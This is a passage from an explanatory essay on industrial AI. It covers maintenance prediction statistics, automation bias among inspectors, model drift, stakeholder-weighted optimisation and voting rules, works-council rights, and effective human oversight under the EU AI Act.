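Suppose three bearings fail at 800, 1,000 and 1,200 hours, and technicians replace two others, still running, at 600 and 900 hours. If the engineers count the replacements as failures, four out of five bearings, or 80 per cent, fail by 1,000 hours. If they leave the replacements out, the figure is two out of three, or 67 per cent. Survival analysis includes each bearing only for the hours it ran. Four bearings were running just before 800 hours and one failed, so an estimated 75 per cent survive past 800 hours. Two were running just before 1,000 hours and one failed, so the estimate halves to 37.5 per cent. The estimated share that fails by 1,000 hours is therefore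 62.5 per cent.

This method assumes that the replaced bearings were no closer to failure than the others, which is wrong if technicians replaced them because of good alerts. Opening the old bearings helps, as it would with the wheelsets, but it takes two hours per bearing, or 200 hours of workshop time for 100 bearings. Where a failure is cheap and safe, the plant can instead leave a few randomly chosen parts in place after an alert and watch them closely, though it will have to pay for some breakdowns. For parts from a passenger train, it would have to use a test rig.

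*Artificial intelligence-based human-centric decision support framework* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily a plant can overlook this problem. An expert at a medium-sized company accepted nine of an AI's 11 failure predictions over six months, and eight of the nine led to maintenance. The researchers counted the full cost of downtime as saved in all eight cases, which assumes that every component would otherwise have failed. The acceptance rate of 82 per cent, like the replacement rate for wheelsets, doesn't show how many predictions were right.

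### Reviewers who copy the AI

Agreement is an even worse guide when the reviewer has seen the AI's answer. Suppose the AI scores 100 cracked boards as sound. Inspectors judging alone would catch 80 of them, but inspectors who see the scores catch only 40. The chocolate-mould experiments showed several reasons why people miss faults when the AI is wrong. The records now list 60 cracked boards as sound. A model trained on these records will probably become more confident that such boards are sound, and its measured agreement with the inspectors will rise. The next inspectors will see even more confident wrong scores.

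To prevent this, inspectors can spend some extra time judging a random sample of images without seeing the AI's answer. The plant can then evaluate new versions of the model using only those verdicts or results confirmed by later tests.

There is less evidence about how much damage copied errors do in factories. In the 2022 Philips study, Rožanec and colleagues found no improvement over time in one set-up where the software supplied some of the labels. They first suspected wrong labels, but the software had labelled under 1 per cent of the images in that set-up, most of them correctly. Accuracy did improve when images arrived one at a time, although the software labelled more of them. They also tried to improve the model's calibration by treating its own predictions as correct, but this didn't help any of the three methods they tested. This isn't surprising, because a model's predictions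 contain no new information about its mistakes.

### Drift and the decision to retrain

Even a model trained on perfect labels can become less accurate when products, lighting or machines change, a problem known as drift. A plant can check for drift in the images, the AI's verdicts and its errors.

Wang and colleagues' distance measure tracks how far images are from the typical ones, so it rises if a new lamp makes them all brighter. Another easy check is to count the AI's verdicts. If it normally flags 3 per cent of 1,000 items per shift, chance will nearly always keep the number between 14 and 46, so 60 flagged items should prompt an investigation. Neither check shows whether the AI is making more mistakes. Brighter images may do no harm, and more defects can escape while the inspectors' workload looks normal, as on Pfab and Rothering's circuit boards. Random audits measure the errors directly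 but take longer.

Retraining isn't always the right response. If the camera lens is dirty, someone should clean it, since a model retrained on blurred images may do worse once the lens is clean. Rolling back to the previous version helps if the new version caused the problem, but not if the product has changed, because the old version is even less suited to the new product.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues assign people who know the process to monitor whether the system meets its targets, and machine-learning specialists to monitor the model and trigger revisions. A weakness of this division is that a specialist may not know that a supplier changed the solder last week. A sensible arrangement would let the shift's quality manager roll back to an earlier version immediately, since that is quick and reversible, but require both the manager and a specialist to approve a new release. If the old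 version is also unsafe for the current product, the manager needs to be able to send every item to inspectors.

### Capturing what workers know

Labels record what an inspector decided but not why. Much of her skill is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words.

*Towards Efficient Pixel Labeling for Industrial Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2025) describes a tool with which a person marks a defect, such as a scratch on a metal nut, with two to five clicks and a short description. The software then draws the exact outline. The person still has to check the outline, because any errors in it will become training labels. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) proposes a screen on which inspectors confirm or override the AI's label and add notes. A timeline would show when people corrected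 the AI, which could reveal, for example, that most corrections follow a tool change. The design draws on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers, but the researchers have not yet tested it.

Rules capture knowledge that an expert can state. In the system that Chen, Lim and colleagues studied, engineers turned the expert's knowledge into rules and compared them with the AI's predictions. If the two conflicted, the expert reviewed the evidence for both. The company changed the rule if the expert sided with the AI, and the system gave the model less weight if the expert sided with the rule. The expert rejected one prediction, although it closely matched the known failure pattern, because it also resembled earlier false alarms. With only one expert, however, the system can't distinguish valuable insights from personal habits.

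Interviews work best when they concern a particular case. "Why did you reject this board?" is easier to answer than "How do you recognise a bad joint?", especially with the image on the screen. Interviews take up the time of the most experienced staff, so a plant might reserve them for cases where a good inspector repeatedly overrules the AI and later tests prove her right.

There is much less in these studies about what workers get in return. The maintenance expert was a volunteer. Oppermann and colleagues' ten principles include less physical strain, training, and keeping recorded knowledge accessible to staff instead of leaving it to the AI, but not pay. A worker who labels 300 images a week at 30 seconds each spends two and a half hours on it. If her production target stays the same, the labelling is extra work, and it trains a system that may later take over part of her job.

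## Whose values the system follows

Someone has to decide how much a technician's sleep matters compared with an hour's outage, because an optimiser can't learn this from labels the way a model can learn what a worn bearing looks like. That decision shapes every plan the software makes and affects all the stakeholders, including customers and neighbours who never use the system.

### Three maintenance plans

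Suppose software proposes three monthly maintenance plans for a waterworks, where an outage leaves households without water. The figures are invented, and costs and prices are in thousands.

| Plan | Cost | Night call-outs | Outage hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 110 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 130 | 2 | 1 |

The software can't choose between the plans until someone sets a price for each call-out and each outage hour. At 0.5 per call-out and 2 per outage hour, plan A costs 100 + 12 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 110.

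| Price of a call-out | Price of an outage hour | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 110 | 118 | 133 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 140 | 128 | 138 | B |
| 3 | 15 | 166 | 167 | 151 | C |

The pumps and the predictions are the same in every row, so the choice of plan depends only on the prices. Leaving out the price of call-outs or outages still sets a price, because the software then treats them as free. If both prices are zero, it always picks A.

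The finance department might give a call-out a weight of 0.5 because that is what the waterworks pays a technician to come in at night. But this leaves out much of the burden on the technician, who loses a night's sleep. Technicians know that burden best, and customers know best how outages affect them, though both gain by overstating the harm. An engineer can estimate how many call-outs each plan will cause, but that expertise gives her no special authority over how much they matter. It therefore makes sense for engineers to supply the quantities and for the people who bear the consequences to have a say in the weights.

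The manager and the technician don't need to agree on exact prices to choose the same plan. If x is the price of a call-out and y the price of an outage hour, B is cheaper than A when 8x > 10 + y, and C is cheaper than B when x + y > 10. When y is 2, B is the cheapest plan for any x between 1.5 and 8, so a manager who prices a call-out at 2 and a technician who prices it at 5 would both choose B.

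### Ways to build values in

A weighted sum puts a price on each consequence and adds up the results. It makes the trade-offs explicit and works for thousands of plans at once. One weakness is that a large enough saving can outweigh any harm, so a plan with 30 call-outs would rank first if it were cheap enough.

A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose plan D costs 124, with three call-outs and two outage hours. It lies between B and C on all three measures, and no other plan beats it on every one. B and C average the same number of call-outs and outage hours as D, but at a cost of 120. Whatever the prices of a call-out and an outage hour, D's total is 4 more than the average of the totals for B and C, so at least one of them is always cheaper and D is never chosen.

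Constraints can lead the system to choose D. If the waterworks allows at most three call-outs and two outage hours, only C and D remain, and D costs less. Constraints suit matters that people refuse to trade, such as safe water pressure. But a limit of three call-outs rules out any plan with a fourth and gives no weight to reducing the number below three. If only A, B and C are available, lowering the limit from four call-outs to three replaces B with C and raises the cost by 20,000 a month, which the person who sets the limit may not realise. Limits can also rule out every plan, as some of the facility managers' constraints did in the cooling trials.

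The software could instead show people every undominated plan. A plan is undominated if no other plan is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. All four plans qualify, but a plan costing 115 with five call-outs and three outage hours would not, because B costs less and has fewer call-outs with the same outage hours. This method discards only plans that nobody should want. The choice then falls to whoever reads the list, who may be a planner with her own preferences and no mandate from anyone else. The list also tends to grow with each new criterion, until nobody can compare the plans carefully.

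Many people find it hard to put a price on a call-out but easy to choose between two concrete plans. Pairwise comparison infers prices from such choices. A technician who prefers B to A implies that 8x > 10 + y, and one who also prefers B to C implies that x + y < 10. Further choices narrow the range. Because people answer inconsistently, the software usually has to look for the prices that best fit most of the answers.

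The software can also apply the same calculation to past decisions, without asking anyone. If managers chose A every month when B was available, it infers that they put a low price on call-outs. But the managers may never have counted the call-outs. The software can't tell a considered judgement from neglect, so it will repeat any neglect in future plans. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes such a record at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. An algorithm that learned from those decisions would have continued to favour the same few organisations.

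### When the majority goes round in circles

The three pairs of prices in the waterworks table could belong to three groups, each of which ranks the plans by its own totals:

| Group | Price of a call-out | Price of an outage hour | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.5 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Technicians | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| Customers | 3 | 15 | C, A, B |

If each group has one vote, finance and the customers choose A over B, finance and the technicians choose B over C, and the technicians and the customers choose C over A. The result is a majority cycle, in which each plan loses to another by two votes to one even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

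If the groups vote in rounds, the order of voting determines the result, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the plan. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C, whereas if it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

Other voting rules avoid the cycle but have their own problems. Under the Borda rule, a plan gets one point from each group for every plan that the group ranks below it. All three plans get three points. If D is added, B and D tie for first place, although D is not the best plan at any prices. The groups could instead add up their totals, which gives 416 for A, 413 for B and 422 for C, so B wins with the lowest. But the customers could then get C by claiming that an outage hour costs them 25 instead of 15. A company should therefore agree on the voting rule before anyone knows which plan would win under it.

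### Value-sensitive design

All these methods start from an existing list of what matters. In value-sensitive design, designers first identify the human values a technology affects. Longo, Padovano and Umbrello (2020), in *Value-Oriented and Ethical Technology Engineering in Industry 5.0*, proposed this approach for factories and found no earlier industrial applications in the literature. Designers repeatedly list the values at stake, study how the technology's features support or hinder them, and ask stakeholders whether the list and the design fit their concerns.

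A value becomes a technical requirement by way of a norm. At the waterworks, the value might be welfare, the norm might be that technicians get enough sleep, and the requirement might be that nobody receives a second call-out within 48 hours. Engineers can't deduce this requirement from the word "welfare", so they have to choose among several possible ones.

Longo and colleagues object to weighing safety against efficiency, and want designers to treat values as requirements from the start. This stops a large saving from outweighing a value, but requirements can conflict. Their list includes both accountability, which involves sharing information about workers' actions so that a problem can be traced to its cause, and privacy, which gives workers a say in what others learn about them.

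Prototype gloves and wristbands track an assembly worker's arm and finger movements and record variations in her heart rate as a sign of stress. A company could use the data to prompt a rest break or to let a manager watch her more closely, and these aims can be hard to reconcile. Value-sensitive design can reveal the conflict before the company buys the equipment, but someone still has to resolve it.

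There is little evidence that the method works in factories. Longo and colleagues discussed prototypes with experts, many of whom they met at an industry conference, but didn't measure effects on workers. They also approached about 100 companies for a survey. Eighteen people answered, about 72 per cent of them managers, and 16 said that workplace technology should definitely embody human values. Some respondents warned that the workers who might benefit most could end up with worse conditions or no job. *Ethical technology design for production systems* (Cardamone, Filice and colleagues, 2025) continues this work at a learning factory and offers recommendations for designers.

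The method can also involve too many people. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) reports the criticism that the method expands participatory design to an unmanageable scale. Longo and colleagues, for example, count governments and the whole biosphere as indirect stakeholders. A plant could start with the groups that bear the heaviest burdens under each plan.

### An algorithm built from 23 people's choices

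412 Food Rescue went further and let stakeholders shape the algorithm directly. It had to balance need against distance, since sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers. Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. The method had five steps:

1. Each participant chose between 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. Eight factors, such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation, described each recipient.
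2. Software found the weights that best explained that person's choices.
3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and later chose which of the two models represented them better.
4. For each donation, everyone's model ranked the eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combined the rankings.
5. A dispatcher saw the top 12 and made the final decision.

Of the 15 people who completed every stage, ten preferred the model learned from their choices and five preferred their own rules. Among the 14 people with published results, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83 per cent of a person's answers on 50 new pairs, compared with 78 per cent for the rules. But one volunteer's learned model predicted only 56 per cent of her answers, hardly better than chance, while her own rules predicted 80 per cent.

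The way of asking also seemed to affect the answers. When one employee wrote scoring rules, she gave more weight to poverty and income. When she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually chose the model based on the pairs because she found it more realistic, though the other appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking. A company that used only one method would have missed part of her view.

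Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave staff 46 per cent of the voting power, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Since each group divided its share equally among its members, each of the three employees had almost five times the influence of a volunteer.

The exercise also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some did, but others gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. One employee suggested that staff mainly heard from the people who complained.

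Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Under it, the half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20 per cent of the donations instead of 5 per cent. The typical recipient would have been in a poorer area, and the median distance would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

These results are promising, but they don't show how much stakeholders' participation contributed, because there was no comparison with an algorithm that the staff had designed alone. Picking recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly, so the algorithm's more interesting achievement was reaching poorer areas without longer drives. The simulation included only some of the dispatchers' practical constraints, and the non-profit had not yet used the algorithm, so real recipients might have refused some of the food.

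### Being asked and being able to decide

A company can consult people and still keep every important decision for itself. *WeBuildAI* distinguishes between using people's input to inform a design and building their choices into the algorithm. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which reviewed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and interviewed 12 of their authors, found that most projects asked stakeholders about particular settings and did not let them make key design decisions.

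Asking technicians to price a call-out consults them about a setting. They might prefer to discuss whether the waterworks should hire a night technician, which none of the three plans includes. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* objects similarly to methods that collect and combine individual preferences. Using the algorithmic assignment of students as its case, it argues that such methods may hold back social justice, and calls for participation that lets people express more than a preference. A simple way to tell whether a group has power or is only being consulted is to check what happens if it says no.

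Critics also find participation slow and unrepresentative. The food project took a year, and eight of its 23 participants attended only the first sessions. Nearly all the participants were white. The people who ate the food took no part, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

Slowness is easier to fix than poor representation. A waterworks can settle the price of a call-out in a few meetings and reserve longer exercises for weights that will apply for years. Skipping participation can also waste time. Lee and colleagues cite software for scheduling school start times in Boston, which was meant to reduce racial disparities. It did not account for other things that mattered to the community, and the city abandoned it after protests. Representation is harder to improve because inviting more volunteers will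 mostly attract more people with free time. The waterworks may have to pay people to attend, or go to them.

### Algorithms that seem fair

Workers can consider an algorithm fair without having had any say in it. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where workers collect products from pick lists. A worker may feel unfairly treated if she has to pick too many items or suspects favouritism. According to Olin Business School (2021), the experiment involved 50 workers and lasted 15 days in 2019. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half received them from a person.

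Both groups' lists in fact followed the same underlying rule, but workers in the machine group rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation. A typical member of that group would therefore rate it as fairer than roughly five in six of the others did. They also picked 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with different workers produced the same main results.

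Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports Bai's explanation that people work better when they believe the procedure is fair, whether or not the outcomes are fairer. This is useful for managers, but it also makes workers' approval poor evidence that a rule is fair. A company could give new staff all the heaviest task lists and still benefit from workers' belief that a machine has no favourites. The title of an experiment published in 2025, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, raises a similar worry.

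People don't always respond well to algorithmic management. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports evidence from a field experiment that the quality of AI-generated feedback raised employees' productivity, but that telling them the feedback came from AI lowered it. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compared lists of cases that managers had assigned with lists from an algorithm at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points.

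The results from Peru and Alibaba are compatible because different things changed. In Peru, the algorithm changed which analyst got which case, so the agency lost whatever its managers knew about matching analysts to cases. At Alibaba, the rule stayed the same and only its apparent source changed. A plant that automates work assignment could therefore benefit from seeming impartial but lose its managers' knowledge of who suits which job. That loss is probably larger for specialised repairs than for picking products from shelves.

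### Works councils in Germany

German employees can have legal power over workplace AI through a works council, which they elect to represent them. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers, describes several kinds of rights. The last column below shows how three of them apply to a maintenance system.

| Right | What the employer must do | Possible use |
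|---|---|---|
| Information | Explain the planned AI, its purpose and its effects on employees early on | The council learns that the software sets the night rota |
| Consultation | Discuss those effects before introducing the system | It argues for fewer call-outs |
| Co-determination | Reach agreement before using the system | It refuses consent until the company limits the use of data on individual technicians |

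If the employer and the council can't agree on a matter of co-determination, a conciliation committee can decide, and its decision can replace the council's consent. The council can also ask a court to stop the employer from introducing a system or to suspend one already in use. If the employer skips a required agreement, a court may rule that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the AI.

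The works council has to understand an objective function before it can argue about it. A 2021 amendment to the Works Constitution Act added references to AI in three places, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*. One makes it easier for the council to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

The works council's most important right over industrial AI is probably that the employer needs its agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This would probably cover a system that records who closed each alert, as well as the test defects and blind verdicts that measure how many faults an inspector misses. A council could accept such measurements on condition that the company uses them to adjust workloads and never to discipline anyone. Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution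 law* explains that councils also have rights over guidelines for hiring, transferring and dismissing employees, even if an AI generates them.

These rights have limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a council's claims over ChatGPT, which employees used voluntarily through their web browsers (Orrick, *AI and German Co-Determination*, 2024). Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* reports regional court decisions that workers in a delivery area can't elect a council there if it has no local management and they take instructions from an app, so the workers whom software directs most closely may have the least collective say over it.

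Some lawyers think the rights already go too far. *The Co-Determination Right of the Works Council* (Wisskirchen and Heinen, 2023) argues that courts have interpreted the monitoring right so broadly that modern AI is considerably harder to introduce. Covington warns that conciliation often delays projects substantially. It also reports that the governing coalition wants companies to be able to introduce AI faster while respecting co-determination, and expects employers' associations and unions to propose changes.

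These lawyers describe rights and risks, mostly from the employer's side. They don't measure how long the delays last, or whether workers get better schedules and plants better systems as a result. A veto plausibly gives technicians more influence over call-outs than a survey would, but none of these sources tests this.

### Can the operator speak for other people?

An operator in the loop may seem the obvious person to protect the interests of people who are absent, because she is there when the decision takes effect and may know about a harm that is missing from the data. The cold store's supervisor, for example, may know that compressor noise keeps the neighbours awake at night.

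She can report the problem and perhaps override the schedule for one night, but it is much harder for her to decide how much the neighbours' sleep is worth. Moving 500 kilowatt-hours from night to day to make the schedule quieter costs up to €100 a night at the prices used earlier. Her manager will see the higher bill, but the neighbours may never learn that she helped them.

The operator's own interests matter too. A waterworks planner who is on call herself has a reason to prefer B or C, and one who works only by day has less reason to avoid A. An inspector may hear about false rejects on the same shift, while customers discover missed defects months later. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that people inevitably project their own desires and interests into AI systems, so overseers need to be able to question these and sometimes restrain them. Their argument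 is conceptual, but the waterworks example makes it plausible. Even a very self-critical operator would lack a mandate, because the neighbours didn't choose her and can't replace her. Works-council members are elected, but only by employees.

Designers who ask only operators what they need can easily forget the other people a system affects. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI's marking of student tests and then designed a better screen for the task. Participants liked making sure that borderline cases got fair marks, which would help students. They also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which would not help a student whose long, dull answer the AI had marked wrongly. The study aimed to make oversight effective and satisfying work, so it was reasonable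 to ask the overseers, but a company that wants to know what counts as fair marking would have to ask students as well.

An operator can protect other people's interests once those people have helped to define them. For example, a cold store could agree with its neighbours on how many compressors may run after 11 pm and show the limit, with the reason for it, on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor could then stop any schedule that breaks the limit and would not have to justify the higher bill. The neighbours would also need a phone number to call and a place at the yearly review of the limit, because the cold store's sensors don't measure the noise in their bedrooms.

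## Authority, responsibility and law

The cold-store supervisor can enforce the neighbours' noise limit only if her stop button works, she can see that a schedule breaks the limit, and she won't lose a bonus for stopping it. These conditions also help determine whether it is fair to blame her when something goes wrong.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She needs the power to change the system or its effects, and enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. She also needs the self-control to decide on an action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other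 people's interests. The table restates each condition as a question for the factory floor.

| Condition | Question | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power | When the inspector rejects a board, does it really leave the line? | Reject ten marked boards and follow them |
| Information | Can she tell that the AI is wrong, and does she know what to do about it? | Show her some of the AI's past mistakes and ask for her next step |
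| Self-control | Can she still concentrate and act late in the shift? | Compare her results in the first and last hours |
| Intentions | Does she lose pay or goodwill by stopping the line? | Read the bonus rules and ask when someone last stopped it |

The first check guards against what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a verdict that nobody acts on. By contrast, an inspector who can halt the line at a cost of 5,000 has real power, even if she hesitates to use it.

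A measure that helps with one condition can harm another. People who have to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But if an inspector must file a report for every override and none for an approval, she may approve outputs she knows are wrong. A plant could reduce this problem by also asking inspectors to explain a random sample of their approvals.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults in an oversight arrangement than for proving that it works. For example, an inspector who seems to meet all four may still miss a fifth of the defects.

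### From monitoring to intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer's work as a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the share of boards that the AI flags falls from 3 to 1 per cent. The operator has to notice the fall, work out whether defects could be getting through, decide whether to inspect every board and, if so, start the extra inspections. If inspectors find no defects among the extra boards, she can return to the normal level of inspection.

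The cycle can break at any step, and the remedy depends on which one. If the flag rate appears only in the next morning's report, the operator needs the information sooner. If she sees the rate fall but thinks the soldering has improved, training might help, but an extra alarm won't. If she makes the right decision at 3 am and no inspectors are on shift, the plant has given her the authority to decide but not the staff to carry out the decision.

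Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In the first, people correct individual outputs as they appear; in the second, they look for patterns over days or weeks and may retrain the model; in the third, they enforce laws and contracts. An operator who can't solve a problem can pass it to another layer. The researchers tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. A shift operator and a software supplier could easily do the same. The trials showed that the template helps people find gaps in planned oversight, but didn't measure whether it prevents harm.

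People with an oversight role may also go back to doing the job that the AI took over. In the workshops on marking student tests, Faas and colleagues gave 12 participants 20 minutes to check the AI's marks for 82 answers, about 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. Afterwards they asked for a clearer role, more insight into the AI, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers and the AI.

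Two of the four groups designed a screen without an accept or reject button for each answer. A maintenance planner using such a screen would be on the loop instead of in it. She would have more time to look for patterns across work orders, but some orders could go out without her reading them. That seems reasonable for cheap, reversible jobs but not for shutting down a machine. The participants were students and researchers, and the workshops did not compare how many errors people caught with different screens, so the designs still need testing.

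### Blame without control

Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Suppose a manager sets a pace of 1,200 boards an hour, which gives an inspector three seconds to approve each one, and a board she approved later causes a fire. The record contains her name and her approval, but probably not the manager's decision about the pace.

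According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. The inspector had too little time to learn what she needed to know, so it is a mistake to blame her. The manager may be responsible instead. The same reasoning applies to the analyst who was overloaded before the East Palestine derailment. Sterz and colleagues also point out that legal responsibility can follow different rules.

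Overseers also seem to feel less responsible when they have less control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. A reviewer without real control may therefore not feel responsible for an outcome that others blame on her.

Green (2022) made a broader objection after studying 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. The policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but he found little evidence that they can. Requiring a human reviewer may therefore do harm by reassuring the public, making flawed algorithms look legitimate and letting agencies avoid accountability for the results.

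Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to anyone who advertises a "human in the loop" without showing what the person contributes. They note that the law can encourage the practice. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company has an incentive to add a token reviewer. (The UK's data protection regulator insists that the human input must be meaningful.)

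Green's objection applies unevenly to factories. A manufacturer pays for many missed defects through returns and lost customers, so it has a reason to check whether its inspectors catch defects. The incentive is weaker when other people bear most of the harm, such as a worker beside a robot or residents beside a railway.

The best reply is that oversight can work if the company tests it and provides enough time and staff. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught errors by automated systems, and argue against dismissing oversight before defining what makes it effective. Green himself wants organisations to show that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so. Both positions rule out relying on a reviewer whose effect nobody has measured, or on one who has an hour for 300 reviews and so gets 12 seconds for each when she needs 30.

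### What a test would measure

Suppose a plant tests an inspector by adding to her queue 60 AI outputs known to be wrong and 600 confirmed as correct. The wrong outputs should include defective items that the AI scored as sound, because a defect the AI has already flagged mainly tests whether she agrees with the AI. She corrects 48 of the 60 wrong outputs and wrongly overrules 12 of the 600 correct ones.

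Her detection rate is 80 per cent, but with only 60 mistakes in the test, the true rate could plausibly be between about 68 and 88 per cent. The test also makes her look better than she is, because one in 11 outputs is wrong and people find more errors when errors are common. If the plant instead inserted one mistake in every 500 items, she would need to review 30,000 items to see 60 mistakes, which would take 100 working days at 300 reviews a day. Five inspectors could finish in 20 days, but the result would then measure the team's performance and give little information about any one inspector.

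In the test, the inspector made four correct overrides for every incorrect one. On the line, the AI might be wrong only once in 1,000 outputs. If she overrode it at the same rates there, she would correct eight of the ten mistakes in 10,000 outputs and wrongly overrule about 200 correct outputs. If the eight were escapes and the 200 were false rejects, then at the earlier costs of 500 per escape and 20 per false reject, she would save 4,000 and lose 4,000, before counting her wages. A plant therefore has to combine both override rates with the error rate it expects on the line.

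The third measure is the time from the first sign of a mistake to an intervention that takes effect. An average can hide dangerously slow interventions. If nine drills take three minutes each and the tenth takes 25, the average is about five minutes. A process that becomes dangerous after ten minutes would look safe, although the intervention came too late in one drill in ten.

The success rates at each stage of oversight multiply. If overseers notice 80 per cent of mistakes, act in time on 90 per cent of those and choose the right action in 95 per cent of the cases where they act in time, they prevent about 68 per cent of the harm the mistakes would have caused, assuming all mistakes are equally serious.

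A test that plants errors for an inspector to catch can include only the kinds of failure someone has already thought of, so a good score covers only familiar mistakes. If managers respond to a low score by disciplining the inspector without first checking her pace, screen and shift length, the test creates a moral crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for problems she had little control over.

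### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the provider, which develops or sells a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires systems that people can oversee effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

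- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 requires the plant, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The plant must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives.

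These duties match the first three of the four conditions fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in the law about the overseer's intentions, so a company could appoint a trained inspector with a working stop button and still pay her for each board she approves. They also think the reference to automation bias is out of place, because tiredness, low motivation and other biases matter too. Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it.

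Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a detection rate. Technical standards are meant to add detail, but they are late. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, this delay has made compliance more burdensome than expected. For now, each company has to work out what effective oversight means for its own system.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk

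An industrial AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act for two main reasons. The first is that it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and software that assigns work based on employees' behaviour or evaluates their performance.

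The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarify what a safety component is. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control or performance optimisation doesn't qualify as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

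| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that sorts shavers by print quality | No | Quality control unrelated to safety |
| Cold-store energy optimiser | No | Performance optimisation, if a failure endangers nobody |
| Model that schedules routine pump repairs | No | The same |
| Software that prevents dangerous pressure in a water network | Yes | Safety component in critical infrastructure |
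| Vision system that stops a robot when a person approaches | Yes, if the machine needs independent assessment | Safety component of a machine |
| Software that assigns repairs by technicians' past performance | Yes | Decisions about employees |

A camera that checks brake discs for cracks is harder to classify. The exception for dangerous failures probably doesn't make it a safety component of the car, because the camera stays in the factory and isn't part of the car, even though a missed crack could kill someone. Legal classification is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a plant should inspect. A system that sorts defects can also become high-risk if managers use its records to rate the inspectors.

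Article 4 still requires companies that use ordinary AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Since the amendments, they must take suitable measures but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

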